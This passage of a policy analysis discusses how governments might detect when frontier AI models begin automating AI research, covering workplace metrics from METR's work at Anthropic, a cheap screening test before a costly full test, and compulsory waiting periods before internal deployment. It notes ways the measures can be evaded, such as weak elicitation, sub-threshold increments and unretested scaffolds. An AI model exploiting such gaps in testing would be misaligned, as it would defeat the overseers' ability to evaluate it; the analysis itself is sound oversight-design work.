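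Whether direct evidence comes early enough depends on the measure. A fixed-task study can start as soon as a model is ready, before most staff use it. Changes in headcount or the overall pace of research appear only after staff have been using the model for some time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took another 11 weeks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so delays of this length could become more harmful.

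Inside access doesn't remove all doubt. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about the evidence they had seen.

Some workplace data can still give an early warning. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. That is well short of doubling the overall pace of AI progress, but Kwa made the estimate about four months before Anthropic declared its threshold met.

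Governments should use these measures alongside tests. If the share of research that AI does alone rises quickly, as it did at Anthropic between March and August 2026, that should prompt a new test even if none is due. A scheduled test should still go ahead when the figures are steady, because a new model may be able to do things that staff have not yet tried.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

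A government could save money by requiring a full test only when a model passes a cheaper one with a low bar. In the example of a full research project, the cheap test might ask the model to repair a training script and choose between two simple experiments. Models should be able to do both long before they can complete a full project.

Suppose the cheap test costs $20,000 and flags 95% of models that have crossed the milestone, along with 30% of those that have not. The full test costs $500,000 and misses 15% of crossings. With a 20% starting chance, 43% of models go on to the full test:

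0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.43

The average cost is then $235,000 per model, less than half the cost of giving every model the full test. If the two tests miss crossings independently, together they miss about 19% of them, and the chance that a model has crossed the milestone despite a negative finding rises from 3.6% to 4.6%. That increase is small for the money saved.

The savings depend on the cheap test flagging nearly every crossing. If weak elicitation cut its detection rate to 60%, the two tests together would miss 49% of crossings, more than the quick test misses in the earlier example. A low threshold for flagging can make up for a modest budget but not for a broken scaffold, so even the cheap test needs basic fine-tuning and working tools.

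Evaluators also need the full test ready before the cheap test flags a model. Otherwise the company could use the model for months while evaluators build the full test. If models keep improving at their current pace, the cheap test will soon flag nearly every new frontier model. The two-stage design will then save less, and will mainly help with smaller developers and weaker models.

### A waiting period as time for testing

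Even a thorough test gives a late warning if the company starts using the model for research before the results are in. A compulsory wait would prevent this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one in an outline for US legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

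Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the wait as a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The outline separately calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A law could combine the two by barring the model's use in capability research until the evaluators report.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a waiting period before a company can deploy a model internally. The company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use those weights only for safety testing until the wait ended. The hash would let the auditor check that the company later uses the same weights that the evaluators tested. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, partly because problems with teams of agents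 or very long tasks take longer to find.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

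Fourteen days is enough for one of METR's time-horizon evaluations but shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. A fuller test might need four weeks of elicitation, one week to run the projects in parallel and two weeks for reviewers to judge the results. Those 49 days would fit within a 60-day wait, leaving little time to rerun anything that failed for a spurious reason. An investigation as long as METR's at Anthropic would fit only within the 90-day wait.

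A wait applies to every sufficiently capable new model, including those that have not crossed the milestone, so its cost depends on how much it slows research. Two analyses estimate this with forecasting models from the AI Futures Project:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
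| 60 days | About 2 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one. Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The two analyses share much of their modelling, so their similar results only weakly confirm each other.

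Both analyses treat a short delay as a disappointing result because their goal is to slow AI development by much more. For a government that mainly wants time to test, a short delay is an advantage. If 60 days of testing delays full research automation by only about two months, the wait is a much smaller burden than an indefinite halt, and the company can keep working with its previous model.

The proposal still depends on elicitation, because somebody has to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. A company could use a weak test to argue that its model needs no wait, or release many small improvements that each fall below the threshold. In annawang's version, officials compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

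Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models at certain capability levels. A compute limit doesn't depend on how well anyone elicits a model, which is an advantage when test results are in doubt. But it would slow companies even if their models weren't close to the milestone, so a government that wants to act only when it has to would still need tests.

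Under either version of the wait, a new scaffold for an existing model would not start a new waiting period. To cover that case, a law would have to require a retest before the company used the new scaffold widely in its research.
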